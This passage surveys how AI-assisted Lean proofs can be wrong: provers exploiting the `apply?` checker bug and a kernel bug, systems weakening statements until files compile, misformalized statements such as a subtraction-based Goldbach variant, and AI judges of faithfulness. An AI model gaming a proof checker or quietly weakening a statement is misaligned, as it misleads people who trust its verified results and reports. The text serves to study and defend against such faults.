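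AI models may help find these differences. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about Lemma 8.6, it identified the extra derivative in under four minutes and traced it to the general estimate. However, they had named the lemma and told the model they suspected a mistranslation. Finding such a mismatch in a long paper without a hint is harder, and they describe their manual comparison of the two proofs as delicate and very time-consuming.

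## Provers that exploited the checker, and what stricter checking fixes

The Lean proofs described so far did prove their formal statements. A prover can also get credit without proving the formal statement, if some part of the software around it wrongly accepts its proof.

### Reward for accepted proofs

Developers often train provers by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each output and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical setup. In each round, the prover writes 32 candidate proofs for each of 256 problems. A candidate scores 1 if Lean verifies it and 0 otherwise, and training compares it with the other candidates for the same problem. If Lean accepts only one of the 32, that proof scores far above the average of about 0.03, so the prover becomes more likely to write similar ones.

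This calculation does not depend on why Lean accepted the proof. If the prover happens to produce text that triggers a fault in the checking, it receives the same reward as for a valid proof. On a hard problem, that may be the only attempt rewarded. Training then reinforces the pattern, which requires no intent to cheat or knowledge of the fault. A vacuous training problem would similarly reward looking for contradictions in the hypotheses.

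A high score can include exploits even if training never rewarded them, because many benchmarks count a problem as solved when any one of many attempts succeeds. If a bogus proof gets past the checker once in 1,000 attempts on average, 1,024 attempts have about a 64% chance of producing at least one.

### When one system writes both statement and proof

The risk is greater if the AI system also writes the formal statement. It translates the question, drafts a proof and, if Lean reports an error, revises the code until the file compiles. It may edit the proof or the statement, and weakening the statement is often quicker than fixing the proof.

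Suppose such a system starts from Buzzard's false version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which overlooks that Lean's natural numbers include 0. No valid proof exists, so the system has to change the statement. It could require a and b to be positive, which gives the real theorem, with a proof that would take perhaps 13 million lines. Or it could add the hypothesis that n is at most 2, which contradicts the existing hypothesis that n is at least 3. The file would compile in both cases, but the contradiction makes a very short proof possible in the second.

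A system that can change both the statement S and the proof P can succeed with any pair in which P proves S, even `2 = 2` with the proof `rfl`. If somebody fixes S beforehand, the system has to prove that particular statement or find a fault in the checker. But if S is false, the system gets stuck, even when the repair is obvious. It should then report the problem to someone who can change the statement, as Maestro did when it refuted benchmark problems without editing their files.

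A system that can change the definitions behind S can change what S means, even if the text of S is fixed. In the discussion that Rute (2025) opened in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Niels Voss notes that an ordinary Lean file mixes statements that people need to trust with proofs that they don't. Code in the untrusted part can affect the trusted part, for instance by redefining addition. Rute proposes separate "challenge files" for well-known open problems, each containing a statement without a proof, so that everyone has the same target. Timothy Chow replies that this is much harder for an ordinary lemma in a preprint, because few people have studied it and the referee would have to compare the two versions from scratch.

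### The `apply?` bug

`apply?` is a Lean command that searches the library for theorems that might help with a proof. If it cannot finish the proof, it leaves a placeholder like `sorry`, and Lean normally gives a warning. A finished proof would normally contain the theorem the search found instead of the command. On 1 May 2025, Wang Jingting pointed out in the Zulip Chat Archive that both example proofs in the appendix of the DeepSeek paper contained `apply?`.

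One of the two was for a problem from the 2005 Putnam competition. The task is to prove that if an n × n matrix has only 1 and −1 as entries, its rows are mutually orthogonal, and it contains an a × b block of ones, then ab is at most n. DeepSeek's prover rewrote ab in a different notation, used `apply?` for the entire problem of showing that the result was at most n, and then changed the notation back.

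Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, traced the missing warning to an interaction between the placeholder and a second error. In Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, the second error stopped Lean before it added the theorem to its records, but the placeholder suppressed the error message. Lean therefore reported no problem, even though the kernel had never received the theorem.

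In the same discussion, Kim Morrison classifies this as a user interface bug. It did not make Lean's logic unsound, since nobody could use the missing theorem to prove anything else. But checks that treated the absence of errors as success missed it. A tool that rechecks compiled Lean files also accepted a small test case, because it examined only the theorems that were there. Running more kernels would have had the same weakness. An autograder that Rob Lewis had written for students' homework looks up the assigned theorem by name, so it reported that the declaration was missing.

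Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three affected proofs, one in miniF2F and two in PutnamBench. Removing the miniF2F proof lowers the prover's best result there only from 217 to 216 of 244 problems, or from 88.9% to 88.5%. The effect on PutnamBench could be larger. Ren and colleagues had reported that their small model solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the large one could not, which raised the combined total from 49 to 62. They noticed that the small model often used cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets, and discussed this under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning". Both bogus PutnamBench proofs came from the small model and used cardinal numbers in this way, which triggered the second error.

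Training that rewarded the exploit would explain the frequent detour, but Ren and colleagues do not compare how often the model used it before and after reinforcement learning, so the pattern may have another cause. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained this way "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". Someone designing a checker can reasonably assume this, but these three proofs are far from enough to establish it. Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. He was discussing agents that deliberately look for bugs, whereas a prover like DeepSeek's could pick up an exploit by chance.

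Lean 4.13 removed the original trigger, apparently by accident, and version 4.20 fixed a related case that Zhu found while investigating.

### A disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it relied on a kernel bug. The kernel did not check one part of certain complicated definitions, and an ill-formed expression there could make it accept a proof of `False`, a statement that has no valid proof and implies every other statement. The file could equally well have "proved"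 the Collatz conjecture. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug, and the developers had a fix ready an hour later.

Lean's usual front end would have rejected the ill-formed expression. To bypass the front end, a file has to contain a program that builds the definition and sends it straight to the kernel. Some users suggested restricting such programs, but de Moura argues that this would not help, because an attacker could write the compiled file directly. The kernel therefore has to reject bad definitions wherever they come from.

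The disproof also passed nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. The version in use was a week old and had a different bug from Lean's, which nanoda's developers had since fixed. The proof was built so that the old nanoda would accept the expression that Lean's kernel failed to inspect. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its code for these definitions was ported from Lean's.

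In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) draws a harsher conclusion. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and in this case the second checker failed too. He prefers systems with a smaller kernel, in which users derive complicated definitions from a few basic principles instead of trusting built-in rules for them.

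Evidence since then shows that a second kernel helps, but that two are not always enough. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to look for further mistakes in Lean's kernel. According to de Moura, nanoda caught all the mistakes the system found. This at least partly answers Paulson's objection, though someone went looking for these bugs. Lean's later release notes describe another kernel bug for which nanoda also accepted the bogus proof.

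### The defences

Each of these faults needs a different check:

| Fault | Example | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem is missing | The `apply?` bug | Look up the theorem by name |
| The statement or a definition has changed | A proof file that redefines addition | Compare with a separate, trusted file |
| The proof assumes its conclusion | Citing one of ProverBench's 199 axioms | Permit only the standard axioms |
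| The proof relies on faulty compiled code | A calculation that the kernel never repeats | Permit only the standard axioms |
| The kernel has a bug | The Collatz disproof | Run several up-to-date kernels |

Comparator combines most of them. According to Lean's *Comparator* documentation, it compiles the trusted challenge file and the prover's solution file each in a sandbox, which restricts what programs can do to the rest of the computer. It does this because compiling a Lean file can run programs inside it. (Buzzard took the same precaution with Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.) Comparator then checks that the theorem and every definition used in its statement are the same in both files. Finally, it checks the axioms and passes an exported copy of the solution to the kernel.

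Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that comparator does not address the `apply?` bug. That seems mistaken, since comparator requires the compiled solution to contain the named theorem, much as Lewis's autograder does.

Exporting the solution protects against some kernel bugs but not all. According to Lean's release note for version 4.32.1 (2026), a bug that Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol could be exploited only by a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, so comparator was safe from it. The Collatz bug, fixed six days later, did get through comparator, because the bad definition remained in the exported copy.

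Permitting only Lean's three standard axioms also rules out `native_decide`, a command that proves a statement by running compiled code. The kernel accepts the result through an additional axiom instead of repeating the calculation, so a bug in the compiler or in an ordinary library function can make a false theorem provable. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploits a bug in the function that extracts substrings. Lean marked the proof as checked, although the kernel was not at fault.

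Lean now comes with four additional kernels to guard against kernel bugs. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes a single command that checks a project with all of them. Claude wrote one of the four, con-leche, under Breitner's supervision, along with a proof that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Con-leche therefore cannot accept a proof of `False` if set theory is consistent. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. A bug in Lean's compiler could still affect it, so Breitner also used AI to translate it into Rust, where the same compiler bug is unlikely to occur. De Moura warns that the present method will not scale to the billion-line libraries that some people have proposed.

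The proof about con-leche also establishes a formal statement, which could itself be misformalized. Somebody has to read that statement to know that "consistent" means what it should.

If a benchmark states an open conjecture as a theorem with `sorry` for a proof, Lean adds it to the environment, and a prover can cite it as though someone had proved it. An axiom check would reveal this, but a scoring program that looks only for errors might miss it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend the keyword `proof_wanted`, which makes Lean check that the statement is well formed without adding it to the environment. They also recommend turning off a feature that treats some undeclared names as new variables. When it is on, a typo can silently change a statement, so turning it off is one of the few strict settings that also catch misformalized statements.

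Comparator guarantees less when the solver has to supply part of the statement, because the answer can be empty, as in the repaired miniF2F. For example, a solver asked whether the Riemann hypothesis is true could answer with the hypothesis itself and prove that it is equivalent to itself. The documentation therefore requires an additional check of every such answer, possibly by a person.

### A false Goldbach theorem that passed six kernel checks

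None of these checks can establish whether the person who wrote the trusted statement asked the right question. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) demonstrates this with Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The experiment requires odd primes p and q with p + q = n for even numbers n ≥ 6.

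The formal statement replaces that equation with

(p + q) − n = 0.

The two equations are equivalent for integers. But subtraction in Lean's natural numbers stops at 0, so the new equation holds whenever p + q is at most n, and p = q = 3 works for every n in the problem.

For n = 20, the prover can present the primes 3 and 3 as its answer. Their sum is 6, and 6 − 20 is −14 in the integers, so the condition fails, but in Lean's natural numbers 6 − 20 is 0, so the condition holds. A correct answer would be 3 and 17, or 7 and 13. Karazoupis checked the pair 3 and 3 against 999,998 even numbers and found it correct only for n = 6.

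The online version of comparator accepted the proof, which passed all six kernel checks and used no `sorry` or added axioms. The acceptance was correct because the formal statement is true, but it means only that for each n there are two odd primes whose sum is at most n. Writing p + q = n would fix the statement. Adding the condition n − (p + q) = 0 would also work, since the two subtraction conditions together imply p + q = n.

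This is a single author's demonstration with a deliberately misleading statement, so it does not show how often such errors occur. The benchmark audits had already found accidental errors of the same kind, and the demonstration shows that the strictest checks available in December 2026 do not catch them. Karazoupis argues that a similar error would be easier to miss in a project of several million lines, but acknowledges that if the statement and its definitions are faithful, the rest of the code cannot make an invalid argument valid.

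Stricter checking can therefore stop most forged proofs, and new kernel bugs should become harder to exploit as the number of independent checkers grows. But stricter checking doesn't catch a misformalized statement that has a valid proof. In Rute's discussion, Alexeev, who had given Aristotle the easy version of Problem 124 a month earlier, called misformalization the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat.

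## Automatic tests and AI judges of formal statements

The false Goldbach statement passed every check of its proof, but a cheap test of the statement itself would have exposed it. In Lean it looks roughly like this:

```
∀ n : ℕ, Even n → n ≥ 6 →
  ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ Odd p ∧ Odd q ∧ (p + q) - n = 0
```

Because subtraction stops at 0, p = q = 3 works for every n.

### Five mechanical tests

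A program that searches for counterexamples among small values would find that the primes 3 and 3 work for n = 6, 8, 10 and so on, and would report nothing, because the statement is true. The search can also miss false statements. The claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime holds for every integer from −10 to 10, a range that Ammanamanchi and colleagues' program uses, and first fails for positive n at 40, where the value is 41². A program also cannot test every infinite group or every smooth flow.

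**Proving the negation.** A prover can refute statements about infinite objects by argument, as Maestro did with the power series in PutnamBench. It has to negate the whole statement, which for Goldbach means proving that some even n of at least 6 has no suitable primes. If a tester negates only the conclusion and the hypotheses contradict each other, the prover can prove both the original and the negated version. The misformalized Goldbach statement also survives this test, because it is true and can't be refuted. A failed refutation is weak evidence anyway, because the prover may not be good enough.

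One example that satisfies every hypothesis is enough to show that the hypotheses can hold together. If they require n to be even and at least 6, for instance, n = 6 works. When a proof already exists, another option is the test that Mei and Douglas (2026) use in *Beyond LLM Judge*. They replace the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and compile the same proof again. If it still compiles, the proof works for any conclusion, most likely because it derives a contradiction from the hypotheses.

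An example can satisfy a theorem's hypotheses and still be useless. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem about random quantities that can be thought of as winnings in a fair game. Each round's winnings should become known only after the round, and their expected value beforehand should be 0. The formal version required the winnings to be known beforehand. The expected value of a known amount is the amount itself, so the winnings must be 0. The hypotheses can therefore hold only in a game where nobody ever wins or loses anything.

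In one test, someone who understands the question writes down an easy, known consequence of it, and a program tries to derive that consequence from the formal statement. For example, Goldbach's conjecture implies that two odd primes add up to 20. The incorrect formalization implies only that two odd primes have a sum of at most 20, so the derivation fails.

The program must not be able to prove the consequence without the statement. The claim that 20 is the sum of two primes is therefore a poor test, because 3 + 17 = 20 proves it directly. A better test is the claim that every odd number from 9 upward is the sum of three odd primes. This follows from the real Goldbach conjecture in one line, by subtracting 3, and no simple tactic could prove it from scratch.

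The last test is whether simple tactics can already prove the statement. Mei and Douglas try `rfl` and `simp`. These tactics don't supply the primes, so for this statement the program would also have to try a few small numbers. With p = q = 3, the tactic `omega`, which handles whole-number arithmetic, proves at once that 6 − n is 0. A famous conjecture from 1742 should not be that easy to prove, but many textbook exercises are, so the test is informative mainly for statements known to be hard.

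Small changes to the statement show how much the kind of fault matters. In each version below, n is even and the statement asserts the existence of odd primes p and q.

| Version | Fault | Counterexample or refutation | Can the hypotheses hold? | Does 20 = p + q follow? | Do weak tools prove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n ≥ 4, p + q = n | False | Yes, n = 4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| n ≥ 6 and n prime, p + q = n | Vacuous | None | No | No | Yes, given that 2 is the only even prime |
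| n ≥ 6, (p + q) − n = 0 | Weakened | None | Yes | No | Yes |
| n ≥ 6, p − q = n | A different question | None | Yes | No | No |

The last version has a minus sign typed in place of a plus. It states that every even number from 6 upward is the difference of two odd primes, which is also a hard question. Small cases hold (6 = 11 − 5 and 20 = 23 − 3), so checking them does not reveal the error. Only the test against the known consequence catches it, and that is the only test that requires someone who understands the question.

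Formulas can also be tested numerically. Mei and Douglas are formalizing the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a standard reference work, and where possible they have a program evaluate both sides of an identity at sample points. This can catch a wrong sign before anyone attempts a proof. It doesn't catch an exceptional point outside the sample, or a domain that is too small, since the formula is still true there.

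### Comparison with a trusted statement

If an expert has already written a faithful formal statement, a program can compare a new one with it. Liu, Zheng and colleagues proposed one such measure, BEq, in 2025, and Poiroux and colleagues developed variants. Two statements count as equivalent if Lean can prove each from the other. This allows for harmless differences, such as n = p + q instead of p + q = n.

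Logical equivalence is a very weak relation between theorems. If A and B both have proofs, B can be proved from A by ignoring A and repeating the proof of B, and likewise A from B. Any two proved theorems are therefore provably equivalent, including `2 = 2` and Fermat's Last Theorem, and so are any two refuted statements. If the proof may use unlimited tools, an equivalence check shows only whether the two statements have the same truth value.

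*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) has this problem in its definition of faithfulness. It calls a formal statement faithful if it is provably equivalent to nearly all the formal statements that competent mathematicians would accept as translations of the question. Since Fermat's Last Theorem now has a formal proof, `2 = 2` is a faithful translation of it by this definition.

The comparison works only if the tools are strong enough to recognize a reworded statement as equivalent but too weak to prove either theorem independently. Simple arithmetic can derive (p + q) − n = 0 from p + q = n but not the reverse, so a weak tool correctly reports that the second version of Goldbach is weaker. A prover that could prove Goldbach's conjecture would report that the two are equivalent.

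Weak tools also reject some faithful translations. Goldbach's conjecture is equivalent to the statement that every whole number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The usual form implies this one because subtracting 2 from an even number greater than 5, or 3 from an odd one, leaves an even number greater than 2, which is a sum of two primes. Conversely, if n is an even number greater than 2, then n + 2 is a sum of three primes. Three odd primes would have an odd sum, so one of the primes is 2, and the other two add up to n. An undergraduate can follow this proof, but a program limited to rewriting and simple arithmetic may not find it.

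The right strength for the proof tools also depends on the material. Tools too weak to prove a research theorem may still be able to prove two different textbook exercises, and the exercises would then wrongly count as equivalent. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) requires a proof of equivalence to use its hypothesis, which rules out proofs that ignore the hypothesis and prove the conclusion directly. A proof can still meet this requirement by using the hypothesis in an unnecessary step.

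Other measures compare the structure of the formulas without using proofs. GTED, for example, treats each formula as a tree of operations. *The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (2026) describes a case in which GTED rejected a correct translation because of a superficial rewriting. Such a measure could also accept an incorrect translation, since p − q = n and p + q = n differ in only one symbol.

The trusted statement may also be wrong. *The Signal-Coverage Matrix* found errors in reference statements. One contained a different sum from the one in the question, so a correct translation would fail the comparison. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audited formal specifications for computer programs and found defects in specifications that had passed an equivalence check. Some defects surfaced only when Claude tried to prove that a program met its specification.

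None of this helps much with a new conjecture, because nobody has written a trusted formal statement of it yet, and if someone had, the new translation would be unnecessary.

### Independent translations and back-translation

A second translation can substitute for a trusted statement. If two AI systems formalize Goldbach's conjecture separately, and one writes p + q = n while the other writes (p + q) − n = 0, weak tools can derive the second from the first but not the first from the second, which shows a person where to look. The method fails if both systems make the same mistake, and it raises false alarms when they produce forms whose equivalence takes some work to prove.

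In back-translation, one AI system sees only the Lean code and translates it into English, and a second compares the result with the original question. Mei and Douglas first remove the comments from the code, since the comments might reveal what the statement was supposed to mean. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) requires the judge to decide, before giving a score, whether the back-translation implies the original and whether the original implies the back-translation. If the back-translation doesn't imply the original, the formal statement is usually too weak or about something else.

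This procedure could easily miss the fault in the false Goldbach statement. A literal translation back into English would be "there are odd primes p and q with (p + q) − n = 0". A judge who reads this as ordinary arithmetic will take it to mean p + q = n and find a perfect match, unless the translation states that subtraction stops at 0. The judge can also miss contradictory hypotheses, because each one may look reasonable in English. Mei and Douglas added their test for vacuous proofs after a judge approved the back-translation of a formula about the zeros of Fresnel integrals. The formula's hypotheses about the order and completeness of the list of zeros contradicted each other.

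Ospanov and colleagues compared an automatic judge based on back-translation with their own checks by hand. They gave Herald, an AI translator, 128 attempts at each miniF2F test problem. The judge found an acceptable translation for 97.5% of the problems, but they put the figure at 62.7% after checking by hand. For the Kimina translator, the figures were 98.4% and 90.6%.

The large number of attempts probably explains much of this gap. When each translator had only one attempt, an AI judge was stricter than the human reviewers. It accepted 49.6% of Herald's translations and 58.6% of Kimina's, while the reviewers accepted 55.3% and 88.1%. With 128 attempts, the judge needs to make only one mistake for a bad translation to pass. If it wrongly accepts 2% of bad translations, and its mistakes are independent, it will accept at least one of 128 bad translations about 92% of the time. A system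 that keeps revising a statement until a judge approves it runs the same risk.

### How well AI models find faults

A judge can also read the question and the Lean statement side by side. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested this on 92 problems whose labels came from user reports and from comparisons with corrected versions. The AI model answered six questions about each problem, one for each type of error, for a total of 552 answers.

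GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors (its recall), but only 24% of its alarms were correct (its precision). Together with its overall accuracy of 54.6%, these figures imply roughly 84 real errors and 320 alarms. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a judge that never raised an alarm would have been right about 85% of the time. More importantly, the alarms average more than three for each of the 92 problems, so a person who followed them up would have to reread almost the whole set.

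The F1 score combines precision and recall and is high only if both are high. It varied greatly by type of error:

| Type of error | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The informal question is wrong | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Content is missing or added | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| The translation is wrong | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Wrong domain, such as ℕ for ℤ | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Wrong definition | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Wrong quantifier or index | 0.39 | 0.33 |

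Both models were better at spotting an omission than at deciding whether a formula that looks complete has the right meaning. Overlapping categories may account for some of the low scores. A forgotten "n is positive" could count as missing content or as a wrong domain, and a judge that finds the fault but assigns it to the other type makes an error on each type.

Models did better on a narrower task. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave them 55 warnings from their checking programs, such as a possible division by zero, and asked whether each pointed to a real fault. Gemini 3.0 Flash was right in 83.3% of cases, at a total cost of nine cents. DeepSeek-V3 recognized every real fault but was right in only 68.5% of cases, because it also accepted nearly all the false alarms. In this task, a program has already found the suspicious expression, and the model only has to look for a condition that makes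 it harmless.

### Newer judges and rarer faults

By November 2026 the results were better. Qiu and colleagues collected 197 formal statements from 18 Lean projects, along with the definitions each depends on, and asked six models whether the statement matches its source. The reference labels call 110 of the statements misaligned, so a judge that always answered "misaligned" would be right 55.8% of the time. Each model worked with two prompts, a short one and a longer one that demands a structured comparison. These are the accuracies of the four models that did best with the short prompt:

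| Model | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 82.7% | 74.6% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 70.1% | 77.7% |
| Jev 1.14 | 64.5% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 61.4% | 65.0% |

With the short prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol missed 21 misaligned statements and wrongly rejected 12 faithful ones. With the structured prompt, it missed 8 and wrongly rejected 39. Which prompt is better depends on whether catching more misaligned statements is worth the extra time experts would spend checking wrongly rejected ones.

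These figures may overstate GPT-6.1 Sol's performance. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, proposed the reference labels, and a person decided only the cases it was unsure about. If the two models tend to make the same mistakes, some of GPT-6.1 Sol's wrong answers would match the labels and be counted as correct.

An AI judge can also reach a correct verdict for a wrong reason. One source requires a finite integral domain, a number system in which addition, subtraction and multiplication work as usual and a product is zero only if a factor is. The formal version does not require subtraction. GPT-6.1 Sol correctly rejected the statement, but it dismissed this difference, on the grounds that any finite system of the weaker kind could be made into a field, where one can also subtract and divide, and objected to something else. Qiu and colleagues give a counterexample with two elements, 0 and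 1, where "or" serves as addition and "and" as multiplication. Since 1 + x is always 1, nothing can be added to 1 to give 0. A repair based on the model's explanation would not have added the missing subtraction requirement.

Half or more of the statements in such trials are faulty, so a judge's rejections look more reliable than they would be in practice. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes an AI system that formalized 20 research papers on optimization. Experts judged 473 of its 494 items faithful and the other 21 unfaithful. On these items, a judge with GPT-6.1 Sol's error rates under the short prompt would have caught about 17 of the 21 and wrongly rejected about 66 of the faithful ones, so only about one in five of its rejections would have been correct.

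Zhang and colleagues similarly found that when GPT-5.2 judged translations by newer models, only 4 of its 54 rejections were real translation errors. As translators improve, people who check a judge's rejections will spend more of their time on statements that were translated correctly.

Combining tests reduces the number of faults that get through, at a price. Mei and Douglas accept a statement only if it passes their AI judges and fails neither the numerical nor the vacuity test. They tried this on 471 statements from their own project, 289 of them incorrect, including some that they had altered on purpose:

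| Method | Incorrect statements accepted | Correct statements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Combined tests | 5 | 45.1% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 28 | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.5, 16 statements at a time | 45 | 13.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 72 | 12.1% |

The combined method includes GPT-5.5's verdict and lets any one test block a statement, so it was almost bound to accept fewer errors than GPT-5.5 alone. The more useful finding is that people would also have to review nearly half of the correct statements.

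Forcing a judge to choose between "faithful" and "unfaithful" is a problem when the question is vague. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) also lets the judge answer "not decidable" if reasonable readings of the wording lead to different verdicts, and the judge must then identify the ambiguous phrase. For Erdős Problem 741, that phrase would be "positive density". A person who receives this answer knows what to ask the author, whereas a plain "unfaithful" might only prompt another translation.

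### Do judges share blind spots?

A natural response to unreliable judges is to use several and trust them when they agree. This works well only if their mistakes are independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten AI judges on general tasks and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. A standard formula for k judges with average correlation r gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

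k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Ten judges are equivalent to 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5, independent ones, which matches the figure Hossain and colleagues report. As k grows, this number approaches 1/r, so even a thousand such judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that errors were correlated across companies and across two kinds of judge.

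These studies did not use Lean statements. The evidence closer to formalization is thinner:

- Zhang and colleagues found that two judges from different model families matched the majority of human reviewers on 91.5% of cases. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the second family contributed.
- *FormalScience* (2026) compared two older, small judges of Lean translations. Their verdicts were only weakly correlated (0.28 to 0.37), mainly because one was much stricter. Two good judges would also agree often, so a correlation between verdicts does not by itself reveal shared errors.
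- *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) has an anecdote about a proof that GPT-6 Pro had repaired. Three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex, both also from OpenAI, found nothing wrong. A separate tool called OSVerify then found an error that broke the proof.

The anecdote concerns the review of a proof written in prose, but a judge comparing a formal statement with the original question can also miss a change of meaning. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), a logic puzzle asks about "a design by Max". The AI translator expressed this with the predicate "Adores", which makes Max an admirer of the design instead of its creator, and the AI judge did not object.

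In 2026 Rammal and colleagues used AI systems to translate 26 textbooks into Lean and relied mainly on other AI systems to compare the statements with the books. According to *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), the result contained many incorrectly formalized statements. Bastounis and colleagues report that Lean experts found mistakes quickly once they looked.

Judges from the same family therefore probably share blind spots, and adding judges from another family removes only some of them. Mechanical tests help because they fail for different reasons. For example, `omega` checks arithmetic by a fixed procedure, so training shared among the judges cannot cause it to miss that 6 − n is 0.

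### What people still have to supply

Every method described here relies on people at some point, though not for the same thing.

| Method | Human-written reference | Human labels | Human adjudication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples, refutations, contradictory hypotheses | No | No | To decide how to repair the statement |
| Weak tools | No | No | To decide whether an easy proof is suspicious |
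| Known consequences | Yes, the consequences | No | When a derivation fails |
| BEq and similar measures | Yes, a faithful formal statement | To find the right strength of tools | When the tools find no proof |
| Independent translations | No | To measure shared errors | When the translations differ |
| Back-translation and AI judges | No | To measure error rates | For alarms, and for approvals that matter |

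Labels need checking as well. Experts who reviewed the alarms from Mei and Douglas's method confirmed 61 defects among statements that *Beyond Compilation* had labeled correct. They also found 205 defects in RLM25, a collection of 617 pairs from research-level Lean projects. Mei and Douglas had assumed these pairs were correct because RLM25 came without labels.

The best results come from projects in which an AI system prepares the comparison and a person decides. In the audit of statements from the Annals of Mathematics, Browning and colleagues gave AI models each paper and its Lean file. They asked the models to look for subtle errors in the statement or in any definition it uses, and told them not to attempt a proof. The models found mistakes that earlier reviews by hand had missed, and people then corrected them.

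*EconCSLib* (2026), a Lean library for research in economics and computation, shows the paper's statement, the Lean statement and a blind back-translation on one screen, and a human reviewer records whether they match. Mei and Douglas likewise send difficult cases to an expert and let AI systems make the simple repairs. They formalized about 1,000 entries of their reference work in two person-months. Those entries are mostly single formulas with a precise source, so research papers would surely take longer.

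### HumanLean

Computer scientist Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich has built a tool for cases where a paper and its Lean code do not match. Cole (2026), in *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update*, reports that the group found inconsistencies in publications by OpenAI and Axiom and in 29 other AI-assisted proofs. In some cases, the code did not correctly state the paper's main theorem, a fault that Xena counts about 38 times in OpenAI's October release. In others, the code proved the theorem by a different method from the paper's.

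HumanLean is a tool meant to produce formalizations that people can read. It makes explicit both a paper's assumptions and the results it cites from elsewhere. Vechev's team formalized nine papers from various fields, and human reviewers found no mismatches.

Nine papers is a small sample. A system that left out the main theorem in about 13% of papers, as OpenAI's Lean code did, would still handle all nine without a failure more than a quarter of the time. The test also measured how well the team could write new formalizations, which is a different skill from finding faults in existing ones. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes LeanTrail, a tool for finding such faults. For each theorem in a paper, an ordinary program picks a short list of candidates from the Lean code, and a language model then decides whether any of them matches. This should make it easy to identify a file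 that contains only Corollary 5.4.

Leonardo de Moura told Cole that "mistakes in stating problems are serious", but he questioned whether one more AI tool is the solution. He worries less about code that follows a different argument from the paper's, since Lean has checked the theorem either way. His doubt applies more to tools whose verdict people simply accept, which may miss the same errors as the translator, than to tools that make the code easier for a person to judge.

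Vechev's reason for building one is that there are "not enough human experts" for the current volume of AI-written mathematics. However, experts need to read only a small part of it. For ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026, El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, counts 20.6 megabytes of proofs but only 55.6 kilobytes of statements that need a human reader, about the length of a 9,000-word article. Those statements include 218 definitions written specially for the results, and judging them requires people who know both Lean and the subject of each result.

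## Whether the match can be proved or computed

Experts who can read formal statements are scarce, so it would help if a program could settle whether a statement is faithful. Bastounis and colleagues use a theorem about computability to argue that no program can do this in every case. An older and more general objection is that a proof connects formal statements with one another, and a question asked in prose is not a formal statement.

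### A number that may not exist

Bastounis and colleagues begin by imagining a textbook author who defines N as the least natural number n for which an equation with whole-number coefficients, such as x² + y² = n, has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1, which looks too obvious to need a proof.

The remark is correct for x² + y² = n. The equation has solutions for n = 0, 1 and 2 but none for n = 3, so N = 3 and r = 1/4, and both sides equal 25/16. With four squares instead of two, N does not exist, because Lagrange proved in 1770 that every natural number is a sum of four squares. Then r does not exist either, and a reader who does not know Lagrange's theorem would not notice that the remark refers to nothing.

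Bastounis and colleagues give an example in Lean with a simpler equation, x + y = n, which always has the solution x = n and y = 0. Lean's function `sInf` returns the least element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. A translation that defines N with `sInf` therefore makes N = 0 and r = 1, so the remark becomes 2² = 1 + 2 + 1, which Lean accepts. An AI system that revises its translation until Lean accepts it can stop at this theorem about the number 1, even though the textbook's definition gives no number for this equation.

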